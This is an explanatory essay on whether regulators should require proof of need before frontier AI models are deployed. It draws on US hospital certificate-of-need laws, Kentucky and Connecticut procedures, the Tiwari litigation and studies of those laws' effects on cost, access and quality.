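# Requiring proof of need before a frontier AI model is deployed: lessons from hospital certificates of need and environmental review

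## How a test of need differs from a test of safety

Governments license many hazardous activities, and most licensing laws test for safety. An applicant gets permission if the expected harm is below some limit. A smaller group of laws adds a test of need, under which the applicant must also show that the activity meets a need, brings enough benefit or is better than the alternatives. In many US states a company must obtain a certificate of need before it opens a hospital, and US federal agencies that plan a dam or a highway must compare it with not building it (the no-action alternative). Rules and proposals for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have so far dealt mostly with safety. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) called for mandatory US vetting to determine whether such models are safe to release to the public. The stated aim of a bill text published by the New York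 State Senate is that developers take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

Suppose a developer applies to release a model that meets the regulator's safety limit but adds little to what existing models provide. A regulator with only a safety test must approve it, but one with a need test would have to ask what the public gets in return for whatever risk remains, and might refuse.

Similar cases already occur. The US company Anthropic offers both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is the better choice for difficult, complex or long tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra together top the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. Whether the world "needs"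 Fable 5.2 therefore depends a good deal on the tasks in question, and on whether GPT-6.2 Astra would do them instead.

### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model can therefore leave the category without changing, as newer models surpass it. Lawmakers have wanted a more stable criterion. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), both the EU AI Act and a US executive order, since rescinded, used the computing power behind a model to identify high-risk models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of rules up to June 2026, found that US states and foreign governments still disagree on key definitions and on scope.

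The developer trains the model, and the deployer makes it available for use. One company often does both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of where AI practice departs from older risk-management standards, gives Microsoft and Google as examples. The distinction matters more for a test of need than for a test of safety, because a developer can test a model's abilities, but a bank or hospital that builds the model into its own systems knows better what it is for.

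Deployment means making a model available for use by the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff. The definition includes staff because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes, developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, where outsiders see little of them.

The party that bears the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses if the evidence falls short. Licensing puts this burden on the applicant. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) describes a licensed activity as unlawful until the applicant has proven otherwise. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends the same arrangement for AI with a point from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* litigation between New Zealand and France: the party that creates a danger may hold most of the information about it, so that party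 should do the proving. This reason applies only partly to need. A developer knows its own test results and its order book, but its rivals know what their unreleased models can do and how much spare capacity they have.

### Four rules

B is the expected benefit of a release and R is its expected harm, measured in the same units. "Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2,000 units and a certain loss of 2 units both give an R of 2. Four different rules for granting permission can be stated in terms of B and R.

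- **Safety limit:** R < t, where t is a fixed ceiling on harm.
- **Net benefit:** B > R.
- **Comparison with alternatives:** B − R is at least as large as for every feasible alternative.
- **Unmet demand:** D > K, where D is projected demand and K is the capacity that already exists.

The safety limit is a safety test, and the others are need tests. Older industries state their safety limits as numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites US aviation, where failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier models have no limits as definite as these. Their developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger safeguards, which measure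 what a model could do but not how likely anyone is to use it that way.

A release can pass a net benefit test and fail a safety test, or the other way around. If t is 5, a release with B = 20 and R = 6 has a positive net benefit but exceeds the safety limit, while one with B = 1 and R = 2 is within the limit but has a negative net benefit. Raman and colleagues would apply the safety limit first, because they think no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, and would weigh benefits against risks only below that level.

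Weighing B against R is harder than the notation suggests, because each combines very different things. R has to cover deliberate misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects such as mass job displacement, the three groups that the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, takes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. For B, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists outside scrutiny, research, wider innovation and the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories among the benefits of letting anyone download a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. There is no agreed unit for measuring the spread of power, and no agreed rate for trading it against the chance of a cyberattack.

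Comparison with alternatives is a stricter test than net benefit. If the alternatives include no release, which has a net benefit of zero, a proposal that beats them all must also have a positive net benefit. Other alternatives might be a delay, stronger safeguards or a restricted release, meaning deployment only to users approved for stated purposes. xAI has already reasoned this way in its safety framework, which says that a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use might still be worth releasing to certain trusted parties if it would help defenders more than attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the passage, gave xAI only 10% for its go/no-go procedures because the company had set out no clear protocol for weighing benefits against risks.

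The unmet-demand rule, which comes from industries such as electricity, is the only one that includes neither B nor R. Tech Policy Press' *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* describes how it works in US states where one utility holds a monopoly. Regulators review the utility's projections of future demand, and they review its plans for new generation in proceedings for a certificate of public convenience and necessity. They can calculate unmet demand for electricity because one kilowatt-hour is much like another.

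### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the public. The regulator estimates the benefit at 10 and the harm at 2, which is below the harm limit of 5. A restricted release would have a benefit of 9 and a harm of 0.5. Users will want 100 million tasks a month of the kind the model performs, and existing models can already handle 120 million.

| Rule | General release | Restricted release |
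|---|---|---|
| Safety limit (R < 5) | 2: passes | 0.5: passes |
| Net benefit (B > R) | 10 against 2: passes | 9 against 0.5: passes |
| Alternatives (highest B − R) | 8 against 8.5: fails | 8.5 against 8: passes |
| Unmet demand (D > K) | 100 against 120: fails | 100 against 120: fails |

The general release is safe enough and does more good than harm, but the restricted release has the highest net benefit because restriction gives up 1 unit of benefit and removes 1.5 units of harm. A regulator that tested for unmet demand would refuse both releases. If projected demand rose to 150 million tasks, the regulator would approve both, so in neither case would it choose the restricted release over the general one.

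These verdicts could easily change. Had the regulator put the benefit of the general release at 10.5 instead of 10, it would have tied with the restricted release and passed. Nobody can estimate the benefits of a frontier model to within 5 per cent, so the outcome of a case this close depends on who bears the burden of proof. The general release fails if the developer must show that it is at least as good, but goes ahead if the regulator must show that it is worse. The demand figure can also be disputed, because the answer depends on which tasks the regulator counts. If 10 million of the 100 million tasks are hard and existing models can manage only 4 million of those, there is a shortage of capacity for hard tasks despite a surplus overall. Mowshowitz's verdict on Fable 5.2 follows the same pattern.

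The example also assumes that users would get nothing without the release. Usually they would turn to another model. Rival replacement is the extent to which a competitor's model would supply the same benefits and harms. Suppose existing models would supply 9 of the general release's 10 units of benefit anyway, so the release adds only 1. If those models would also cause 1.9 of its 2 units of harm, the release adds 0.1 units of harm, so it still has a net benefit and passes. If they have better safeguards and would cause only 0.5 units of harm, the release adds 1.5 and fails.

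Raman and colleagues warn that if each developer counts only the harm its model adds to that of existing models, risk from AI as a whole could grow exponentially, because small increases from one model to the next would compound. A regulator can guard against this by applying the safety limit to a model's total harm and using the added harm only to weigh it against the added benefit.

### Procedural and substantive tests

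The rules for a need test must also specify what happens when an applicant fails. A procedural test requires an analysis but does not dictate the decision, while a substantive test requires the authority to refuse permission if the applicant fails. If the comparison with alternatives is procedural, the developer in the example must calculate and disclose that its general release scores 8 and the restricted release 8.5, but it may still proceed with the general release. If the comparison is substantive, the regulator must refuse the general release, and the developer can then apply for the restricted one.

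Safety tests can also be procedural or substantive. Some EU rules require developers to give their reasons for proceeding with deployment in a report on the model, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and a duty to give reasons is procedural. An early licensing proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), was substantive because a deployer would receive and keep a licence only if it demonstrated compliance with specified safety standards. US environmental review is the best-known procedural test that includes a comparison with doing nothing. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, classes it as risk regulation in the form of democratic oversight. This suggests that if the analysis cannot block a project, people outside the agency must be able to read it and contest the project for the review to have force. Malgieri and Pasquale criticised the draft EU AI Act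 for keeping the developer's technical justification confidential, which left affected people unable to use it in a challenge.

### The basic case for asking about need, and against

The case for a need test is that the public should get something in return for the risk that remains after a model has met its safety limit. Some developers now support a release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks. Much of the remaining risk falls on people who had no part in the decision, and Kolt (2024) observes that the organizations building AI systems are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms. For example, a model with a harm of 2 and a benefit of 0.5 meets a harm limit of 5 but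 leaves the public 1.5 worse off. Ten such models, each lawful, leave it 15 worse off if their harms and benefits simply add up.

Kaminski writes that risk regulation "typically assumes a technology will be adopted despite its harms", and regulators then try to reduce those harms. In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about the EU AI Act, which they read as assuming that AI systems will be built.

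Refusing a model that truly duplicates existing ones should gain the public next to nothing, because the model should add about as little harm as benefit. This doesn't hold for a new model that brings risks of its own, for example through weaker safeguards or openly published weights. A developer that controls access to a closed model can withdraw it quickly, as Raman and colleagues note, but nobody can effectively withdraw weights once they are published.

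The case against a need test is that nobody can foresee what a new technology will be needed for. People find the uses of a general-purpose model by trying it, so an estimate of B made before release counts only the uses somebody has already thought of. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, argues that when the law forbids trial and error in advance, society forgoes innovation and growth, and that this loss is itself a risk. Even a model with no new abilities can be worth having. By Mowshowitz's account, Fable 5.2 costs considerably less than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and produces output up to 30% faster. A regulator who counted only unmet demand would give it no credit for either improvement.

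This kind of ignorance is a problem for safety tests too, because developers assess frontier models early, and many of the serious harms appear only after other firms have built the models into products and put them to wide use. A regulator that permits a harmful model will often learn of the harm, though perhaps too late to undo it, but if it refuses a useful model, nobody sees the uses people would have found for it, so nothing prompts the regulator to reconsider.

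*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators start from how little they know about a new technology, revise their rules as evidence comes in, and treat extreme risks and opportunities separately. A test of need that followed this advice would favour provisional permission with a review date, or a restricted release that widens as evidence of benefit accumulates. But a restricted release is a poor way to discover unforeseen uses, because its users are approved only for purposes already stated.

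## How hospital certificate-of-need laws decide what is needed

US states have applied a test of unmet demand to hospitals since 1964, and a state agency decides whether each applicant for a certificate of need (CON) passes it. The decision depends heavily on who may dispute it and on how officials count hospital beds, even though beds are easy to count.

### Where the laws came from

Certificates of this kind began with transport and utilities. Railways and airlines had to obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity before entering a market, and utilities still need one for many new power plants, including some that would supply data centers. The theory was that two half-empty railway lines cost the public more than one full one. The requirement closed the airline market almost completely. Congress imposed it on airlines in 1938. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which issued the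 certificates, licensed smaller carriers for local routes but admitted no new trunk carrier (a large airline on the main routes between cities) before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

Health planners also argued that hospital beds create their own demand. Milton Roemer, a health researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested in the 1950s that hospitals will fill any bed they build, an idea now known as Roemer's law. Doctors decide who needs a bed and for how long, and an insurer usually pays, so doctors and patients have little reason to leave a bed empty. According to Cavanaugh and Mitchell's *Striving for Better Care* (2023), the federal government at that time also reimbursed hospitals for their actual expenses, so a hospital that built too much could pass on the cost.

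The theory of the medical arms race, described by Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) in *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?*, explains how competition could lead hospitals to build excess capacity and recommend more treatment to fill it. Insured patients do not shop around on price, and hospitals that recover their costs have little reason to keep prices down. Most US hospitals are non-profit or public and seek prestige as well as money, so they compete by buying technology and amenities, and end up with more capacity than they can use. When they recommend more treatment, patients seldom refuse, because they know less than their doctors and pay little of the cost. Studies generally supported this theory until the mid-1980s. In 1983 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, replaced cost-based payment with rates set in advance, and private insurers also began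 to control costs more tightly. Later evidence suggests that competition makes hospitals more efficient.

New York passed the first certificate-of-need (CON) law for health care in 1964, when hospitals were still normally reimbursed for their costs. Its health department argued that of the many causes of high medical costs, "the construction of unnecessary and inadequate hospital beds is the most readily controlled". A critic from an architecture firm wrote to the governor that the larger hospitals controlled the existing planning councils and had already tried to stop a smaller hospital from building. Twenty-six more states passed similar laws within ten years, according to Mitchell and Slivinski's *After CON*. Congress then approved the National Health Planning and Resources Development Act, signed in January 1975, which threatened to withhold federal funds from states without a CON programme.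 Every state except Louisiana eventually complied. Congress repealed the act in 1986, and eleven states had ended their programmes by 1990.

Most states have kept their certificate-of-need laws. Courtemanche and Garuccio put the number at 35 states and the District of Columbia in January 2024, while Mitchell and Slivinski count 39 states under a looser definition that includes states such as Arizona, where only ambulance services need a certificate. Coverage also varies. Ohio and Indiana apply their laws only to nursing homes, but Kentucky's list has more than thirty entries, including organ transplants, birth centers and hospice care.

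The payment system that first justified these laws is gone, so their defenders now rely more on the argument that the laws help struggling hospitals stay open. Hospitals must treat emergency patients whether or not they can pay, and they cover the loss with profits from other procedures. A specialist surgery center can take the profitable procedures and leave the emergencies to the hospital, so keeping such centers out might prevent the hospital from closing. Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose work the Kentucky Hospital Association funded, think this is possible but report that almost nobody has studied whether CON laws prevent closures.

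### An application in Connecticut

In Connecticut, applicants must first publish a short description of the project and its street address in a newspaper on three consecutive days. On its *CON public notices* page, the state's Office of Health Strategy told applicants to publish the last notice 20 to 90 days before filing. They must also post the notice on their websites and ask to display it in places such as the town hall or library. A rival hospital can therefore learn of a project before the state receives the application.

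Connecticut statute sets the remaining steps. After receiving an application, the agency has 30 days to ask for anything that is missing. The applicant must supply it within 60 days, or the agency treats the application as withdrawn. The agency should try to make no more than two such requests, and must stop making them six months after it received the application. Once it declares the application complete, it has 90 days to decide, which it may extend by up to 60. If nothing is missing and the agency doesn't extend its review, an application can take about 140 days from the last newspaper notice. That includes 20 days before filing, up to 30 for the completeness check and up to 90 for the review.

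A public hearing is easy to trigger. Three individuals can force one by asking in writing within 30 days of the completeness notice, and so can one person representing an entity of five or more people, which includes any hospital. A 60-day limit then replaces the 90-day limit, starting when the agency closes the hearing record.

Under the *2019 Connecticut General Statutes* (Justia, 2019), the agency must make written findings on each of twelve criteria. These include financial feasibility and the effect on the diversity of providers, so an applicant that proves need can still be refused. A certificate is valid for two years and covers only the project the applicant described. The holder cannot sell it, and the agency can revoke it if the holder makes no good-faith effort to build. Without these conditions, a hospital could collect certificates to keep others from using them.

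Much of this procedure will end within months. *2026 Acts Affecting Health Professions and Institutions* (Orlando and Dube, 2026) summarises a law under which a panel of three senior state officials will decide applications from July 2027, with a shorter list of factors and a faster route for some projects. According to *Connecticut CON Law Overhaul*, a guide by the law firm Pullman & Comley, the newspaper notice will disappear. Hearings will become the norm, and an applicant that waives its hearing will also give up its right to appeal to the courts.

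Connecticut's application fee ranges from $1,000 for projects of up to $50,000 to $10,000 for those above $10 million. Some states charge in proportion to the project's cost, with no cap. Courtemanche and Garuccio calculate that a billion-dollar hospital would pay $500,700 in Hawaii and $2 million in Massachusetts, where the rate is 0.2%. For smaller applicants, the cost of advice is usually a bigger concern than the fee. A 2011 article on North Carolina, based on one consulting firm's prices, put the minimum cost of help with an application and a hearing at $27,000. Appeals alone could cost up to $300,000. Connecticut can also bill the applicant for a consultant the agency hires to check the application, though the new law will cap that charge at $100,000.

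### Calculating the need

Agencies usually start from a formula in a state health plan. A simple one for hospital beds uses the patient-day, which is one patient in one bed for one day:

beds needed = (population × patient-days per person per year) ÷ (365 × target occupancy)

In an illustrative case, an area has 200,000 people who spend an average of half a day a year in hospital, or 100,000 patient-days in total. Dividing by 365 gives about 274 patients on an average day. The planners want hospitals to be 80% full on average, so they divide 274 by 0.8 and get about 343 beds. If the area already has 350 beds, it has 7 too many, and an application for more fails.

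With a target of 75%, the same area needs about 365 beds. That leaves it 15 short, so an application for up to 15 beds passes. The target is below 100% because the number of patients varies, and a hospital that was full on an average day would have to turn people away on a busy one. How far below depends on whether planners would rather pay for empty beds or risk full wards, and they can't determine that from data about the area. In this example, the decision changes at a target of about 78%. The decision is just as sensitive to the estimate of hospital use. At the original 80% target, the application would pass if people spent slightly more than 0.51 days a year in hospital instead of 0.5.

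Kentucky's formula for home health care, which covers nursing, therapy and help with tasks such as bathing, counts patients instead of beds and has no occupancy target. Officials calculate the share of each age group statewide that used home health care, averaged over two years. They apply those rates to a county's projected population to get the number of patients it "should" have, then subtract the number it already has. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rate is 2% for every age group. A county of 100,000 should then have 2,000 patients, and if it has 1,800, the formula shows a need for 200 more. A new agency could not enter, because that requires a need of at least 250, but an existing agency could expand, because its threshold is 125.

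Under this formula, a county shows a need if its residents use less home health care than the state average for their age, or if its population is growing or getting older. If every county were equally short of nurses, the formula would show almost no need anywhere.

Any formula built on past use has a similar weakness. Deloitte, a consulting firm that reviewed Kentucky's health facilities for the state in 2013, gave the example of nursing homes. When a full home turns patients away, the figures don't include them, so the projection is too low. Roemer's law implies the opposite error, because doctors fill beds where they are plentiful, and the next plan then treats that use as need. A planner can't tell from the use rate alone which error they are making.

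Capacity can be as hard to measure as demand. In October 2021 Mary & Elizabeth Hospital in Louisville applied to turn 33 of its 298 acute-care beds into psychiatric beds, after another hospital had closed a 22-bed psychiatric unit. Under the state's formula, the area's 1.2 million people needed 185 adult psychiatric beds. The hearing officer refused the application because providers there already held licences for 337. Mary & Elizabeth had reported that only 66 medical psychiatric beds were in operation, though that may be a narrower category. The hearing officer acknowledged in the order that changes to the method "may indeed be warranted". A year later, in March 2023, Kentucky's governor cited an urgent mental health crisis and issued an emergency regulation that let hospitals with occupancy below 70% apply to convert up to 25 beds by a faster route.

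Some states also refuse new capacity while existing providers run below a set level of use. This protects against duplication, but it gives those providers a reason to leave equipment idle. Mitchell and Slivinski, critics of CON laws, raise this as a theoretical possibility and point out that it would defeat the laws' original purpose of discouraging unneeded, expensive equipment.

### Competitor objections

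In all but six CON states, regulators also consider formal objections, including those from incumbents. Incumbents' objections can be useful because incumbents know how much spare capacity they have. Nobody has a stronger motive to find mistakes in an applicant's forecast, but incumbents have an equally strong motive to keep the applicant out.

Kentucky publishes each application in a monthly newsletter, and any "affected person" then has 15 days to request a hearing. Both sides can demand documents, summon witnesses and cross-examine them, and the applicant must prove that it meets all five of the state's criteria. If the applicant wins, its opponent can appeal, and the applicant cannot open while the appeal is pending.

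Kentucky reverses the burden of proof for certain projects. Under what it calls nonsubstantive review, officials presume that the project is needed, and an opponent must show by clear and convincing evidence that it is not. Cavanaugh and Mitchell examined all 262 applications that Kentucky decided between January 2019 and May 2023 and found that 164 went through nonsubstantive review. The state approved 96% of those, compared with 71% of the 98 that went through formal review. Nonsubstantive review handles different kinds of project, most often adult day care, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the burden of proof.

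Within formal review, opposed applications did much worse. The percentages that Cavanaugh and Mitchell report imply the approximate numbers in this table.

| Formal review, 2019–2023 | Unopposed | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 68 | 30 |
| Approved | 57 (84%) | 13 (43%) |
| Not approved | 11 (16%) | 17 (57%) |

Courtemanche and Garuccio describe the 16% and 57% as denials, but some of these applicants may have withdrawn before the state could refuse them. Opposed applications also took longer, averaging 10.2 months compared with 5.4 months for unopposed ones. As far as Cavanaugh and Mitchell could tell, every objection came from a would-be competitor.

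This does not prove that objections cause denials. A hearing costs the objector money too, so incumbents are likely to object where they have the most to lose and the best chance of winning. Suppose 28 of the 98 applications were bound to fail because the formula showed no need. If incumbents objected to 17 of those and to 13 of the 70 sound ones, the table would look exactly as it does even though no objection had changed a decision. A researcher would have to compare opposed and unopposed applications of equal merit to separate the two explanations, and the Kentucky figures do not show which applications were of equal merit. The delay is easier to attribute to objections because hearings take time, but complicated projects may both attract objections and take longer anyway.

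The difference in approval rates between incumbents and newcomers was not statistically significant. But incumbents submitted 76% of the 262 applications, and newcomers who expect opposition may never apply.

Applications to run ambulance services provide better evidence that objections matter. Cavanaugh and Mitchell looked at 32 of them in Kentucky between 2009 and 2022. The state granted nearly 90% of the unopposed applications but only 13% of the opposed ones as submitted. It approved another 13 opposed applications (57%) after the applicant agreed to serve a smaller area and competitors withdrew their objections. The objections plainly changed the result in these cases, though official statistics would record them as approvals. Mitchell and Slivinski observe that dividing territory this way would break federal antitrust law if the state had not facilitated it.

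Denial rates can also understate how strict a CON law is. In one study that Courtemanche and Garuccio cite, West Virginia refused only 4% of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17% because of competitors' opposition. The same study found approval rates of at least 78% in each of seven states, including Virginia and Georgia. An earlier analysis, quoted by Mitchell and Slivinski, found rates of 51% in Virginia and 57% in Georgia. An approval rate is therefore weak evidence of a CON law's strictness unless it is reported with the years it covers and the number of applicants who withdrew.

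### Grace Home Care

Dipendra Tiwari moved from Nepal to the United States in 2008 and later ran an accounting practice in Louisville, where thousands of Nepali-speaking refugees from Bhutan had settled. He and a partner, Kishor Sapkota, planned a home health agency, Grace Home Care, whose staff would speak Nepali. They expected 30 to 45 patients in the first two years. They paid $1,000 to apply for a certificate of need, according to the Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that later represented them.

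Grace Home Care applied in March 2018. Baptist Health, a $2 billion health system with its own home health business in Louisville, objected that the county's calculated need was below the 250 patients required for a new provider. Grace Home Care did not reply, and the state refused the certificate. The objection may have made no difference, because Kentucky cannot approve an application when the formula shows too little need. The formula also did not account for language, so the county counted as having enough care if other agencies had room for more patients, whether or not their staff spoke Nepali.

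Tiwari and Sapkota could have challenged the refusal in state court as arbitrary. Instead, they challenged the law itself in federal court, arguing that it violated their constitutional right to earn a living and existed only to protect incumbents. The Kentucky Hospital Association joined the case to defend the law. In August 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) allowed the suit to proceed and attributed the refusal to competitors who had "convinced Kentucky to block them from doing business". The following April, after both sides had submitted expert reports, the court upheld the law.

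The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed in February 2022. In *Tiwari, et al. v. Friedlander, et al*, Chief Judge Sutton (2022) applied the rational-basis test, which upholds an economic regulation if a legislator could plausibly think that it serves a legitimate purpose. Under this test, the state needs no evidence that the law works. Sutton wrote that one could plausibly believe that agencies with more patients spread their fixed costs further and can afford better training and equipment. A large agency might also find it easier to hire staff who speak its patients' languages.

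Tiwari and Sapkota also challenged the two thresholds. An incumbent can expand each time the calculated need reaches 125 patients, so it could in principle keep the figure from reaching the 250 a newcomer needs. Sutton accepted that this could happen but found a rational basis for the difference. The state had chosen 250 as enough patients to keep a new agency solvent, and an established agency already covers its overheads.

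Sutton nevertheless criticized the law while upholding it, writing that "the judgment that this was a failed experiment has the ring of truth" and that the real defect of CON laws is that their costs exceed their modest benefits. But Sutton thought legislatures rather than judges should weigh costs against benefits, since no two judges would do it the same way. Sutton also wondered whether Tiwari and Sapkota would have a better case if they moved to Indiana, because the Constitution limits a state's power to discriminate against businesses from other states.

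The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in November 2022, according to Law360's *Dipendra Tiwari, et al., Petitioners v. Eric Friedlander* page. By April 2024 the Sixth Circuit had held a different part of Kentucky's CON law unconstitutional, but the rule that kept Grace Home Care out had survived.

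## What certificate-of-need laws have done to cost, access and quality

Researchers had published about a hundred studies of the effects of certificate-of-need (CON) laws by 2022, when Judge Sutton saw some truth in calling the laws a failed experiment. Most of the studies find that the laws keep competitors out. The findings on prices and quality vary much more, and few studies can show whether the laws keep struggling hospitals open.

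### Two reviews of the evidence

In 2024 the economist Matthew Mitchell reviewed 128 studies of CON laws. He counted statistical tests rather than studies because many studies run several, perhaps one on cost and another on deaths. Mitchell and Slivinski added newer work in 2025 and arrived at 448 tests of outcomes that are plainly good or bad for patients and payers. CON laws were associated with a worse outcome in 53% of these tests and a better one in 12%. The other 35% showed no clear difference.

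| Outcome | Tests | Worse with CON | Better with CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per service | 45 | 60% | 7% |
| Availability of care | 88 | 80% | 7% |
| Care for underserved groups | 24 | 88% | 0% |
| All other outcomes | 291 | about 40% | about 15% |
| Total | 448 | 53% | 12% |

The figures for other outcomes, such as quality of care, are the total minus the first three rows, which assumes that no test belongs in two rows. The tally is most lopsided for availability, but that is also the least surprising result, because a law that restricts supply should reduce availability almost by definition.

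In August 2026, Slivinski and Mitchell (2026) repeated the tally for the Cato Institute in *Certificate of Need* and urged states to reform or abolish CON laws. Slivinski works at Cato, which Parduhn (2026), in *New Cato report excoriates certificate of need laws*, describes as a libertarian think tank. Mitchell works at the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favors free markets, and has testified about CON laws to state legislatures more than two dozen times.

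Courtemanche and Garuccio, economists at the University of Kentucky, were more cautious in their March 2026 review. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded their work, but they write that the views are their own, and some of their findings are unfavorable to hospitals.

Courtemanche and Garuccio found that 16 of 20 studies link certificate-of-need (CON) laws to fewer competing facilities or programmes, and that all 14 studies of surgeries per hospital link the laws to more surgeries. Existing hospitals therefore get more of the business, but there is little sign that they charge or earn more. The eight studies of prices are split, and most studies of profits find that hospitals do worse or no differently under CON laws. They offer two explanations. The government sets many hospital prices and insurers negotiate the rest, so a hospital with fewer rivals can't simply raise them. CON laws also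 stop existing hospitals from expanding, and eight of ten studies find fewer beds or scanners per hospital where the laws apply.

On quality, the two economists separate procedures that only hospitals perform from those also available elsewhere. For hospital-only procedures, they give most weight to six studies with causal designs, which compared places before and after a law changed or on either side of a state border. Five of the six found lower quality under CON laws. In one of them, heart-attack deaths were 6% to 10% higher three years after a law took effect.

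Five of the seven studies that cover care outside hospitals found better quality under CON laws. Courtemanche and Garuccio suggest that the application process screens out unsafe new providers, such as surgery centers with no plan for getting a patient to a hospital in an emergency. But two of the seven, both on spinal fusion, share five authors and have nearly the same title, so they may be the same research. Their results were also mixed, with fewer readmissions in CON states but more blood clots and infections. The findings of the two studies with the strongest designs conflict. One found that CON laws reduce scans of little medical value without much effect on useful ones, while the other found that patients in Pennsylvania became less likely to die after hip and knee replacements once the state repealed its law.

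Small and medium-sized hospices did better on some quality measures in CON states, which gives the screening theory some support. But *Certificate-Of-Need Regulation and Healthcare Service Quality* (Fayissa, Alsaif and colleagues, 2020) found that nursing homes' health survey scores were 18% to 24% lower in CON states. The study used instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that affects whether a state has a CON law but affects quality only through that law. Such factors are hard to find, and Courtemanche and Garuccio reject several that other CON researchers have used.

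### Why counting results can mislead

In an earlier version of Mitchell's tally, 51% of the tests counted against CON laws. Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that the same figures could also mean that repeal is almost as likely not to improve matters (49%) as to improve them. A legislator's preferred reading depends on which side has to prove its case. Neither reading accounts for tests that may show no clear effect only because they had too little data.

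Counting studies also gives weak ones as much weight as strong ones. Many researchers just compare states that have CON laws with states that don't. *Examining the Impact of Certificate of Need Laws* (Liang and Lindsey, 2024) did this for Medicare cataract operations between 2017 and 2021. On average, 0.98% of patients a year had the operation in states without CON laws and 0.95% in states with them. The difference was statistically significant only when the sample included Texas, so it may reflect something about Texas other than its CON policy.

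Reviewers can also misread a study. Liang and Lindsey report that the average inflation-adjusted payment for a cataract operation grew faster in states without CON laws, but Courtemanche and Garuccio list the study as finding that spending grew faster in states with them. Mitchell and Slivinski list Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan's 2003 study of several repeals as finding roughly no effect on spending, while Courtemanche and Garuccio list it as finding an increase in hospital spending per resident.

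A change in total spending is hard to judge as good or bad. If a CON law raises the price of an operation by 10% and reduces the number of operations by 5%, total spending rises by 4.5%. If the number falls by 15% instead, spending falls by 6.5%, but patients have lost care that they may have needed. EconoTimes' *Study Links Certificate-of-Need Repeals to Lower Health Spending* (2026) reports the newest estimate. Using data from 1980 to 2020, James Bailey and Shishir Shakya estimate that repeal lowers health spending relative to a state's economic output by 7.6%.

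Comparing how states change over time is usually better than comparing them at one moment. Suppose a state repeals its law and the number of surgery centers rises from 100 to 160 over ten years, while in similar states that kept their laws it rises from 100 to 130. A researcher would attribute 30 of the 60 new centers to repeal. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything about a state that stays the same, such as its geography, but not the effect of something else that changed at the same time as the law.

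States seldom repeal certificate-of-need laws, so many of these studies rest on a single event. Mitchell and Slivinski list sixteen papers on what happened after a repeal or reform, and five of them look only at Pennsylvania's repeal in 1996. Anything unusual that happened in Pennsylvania that year could have skewed the results of all five. Slivinski and Mitchell report that outcomes improved after repeal or reform in 28 of 42 cases, stayed the same in 13 and worsened in one. They call these cases studies in their text, but the cases in their chart are tests, and several tests often come from the same paper.

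Studying several repeals together creates a different problem if they happen at different times. Suppose repeal adds five surgery centers a year in any state, and one state repeals its law in 2000 and another in 2005. After 2005, both gain five a year. A researcher who uses the first state as the comparison for the second will see no difference in growth after 2005 and conclude that the second repeal did nothing. Older statistical methods mixed comparisons like this one with sound ones, and most CON studies that cover several repeals were published before economists understood the problem.

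Studies that compare counties along state borders avoid some of these difficulties. One found 6.4 more MRI scanners per million people in unregulated border counties than in the regulated counties next to them. But companies may put scanners just across the border to attract patients from the regulated side. If so, some of the gap comes from relocated scanners, and ending the law everywhere would add fewer scanners than the gap suggests.

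The laws also differ in which facilities need a certificate, what triggers a review and what information counts, according to the National Academy for State Health Policy's *50-State Scan of State Certificate-of-Need Programs* (2020). One state may be strict with newcomers and lenient with hospitals that want to expand, while another does the reverse. The first law could raise hospital profits and the second could lower them, so a study of both might report an average effect of zero.

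### Heart care in Pennsylvania and New Jersey

Pennsylvania's repeal of its certificate-of-need law tested Roemer's law, the old theory that hospitals create demand for whatever they build. The theory did not hold, at least for coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons reroute blood around a blocked artery. The number of hospitals in the state offering the surgery rose 49%, from 43 in 1996, before repeal, to 64 in 2003. But David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad found no statistically significant change in the total volume of care, according to Mitchell and Slivinski.

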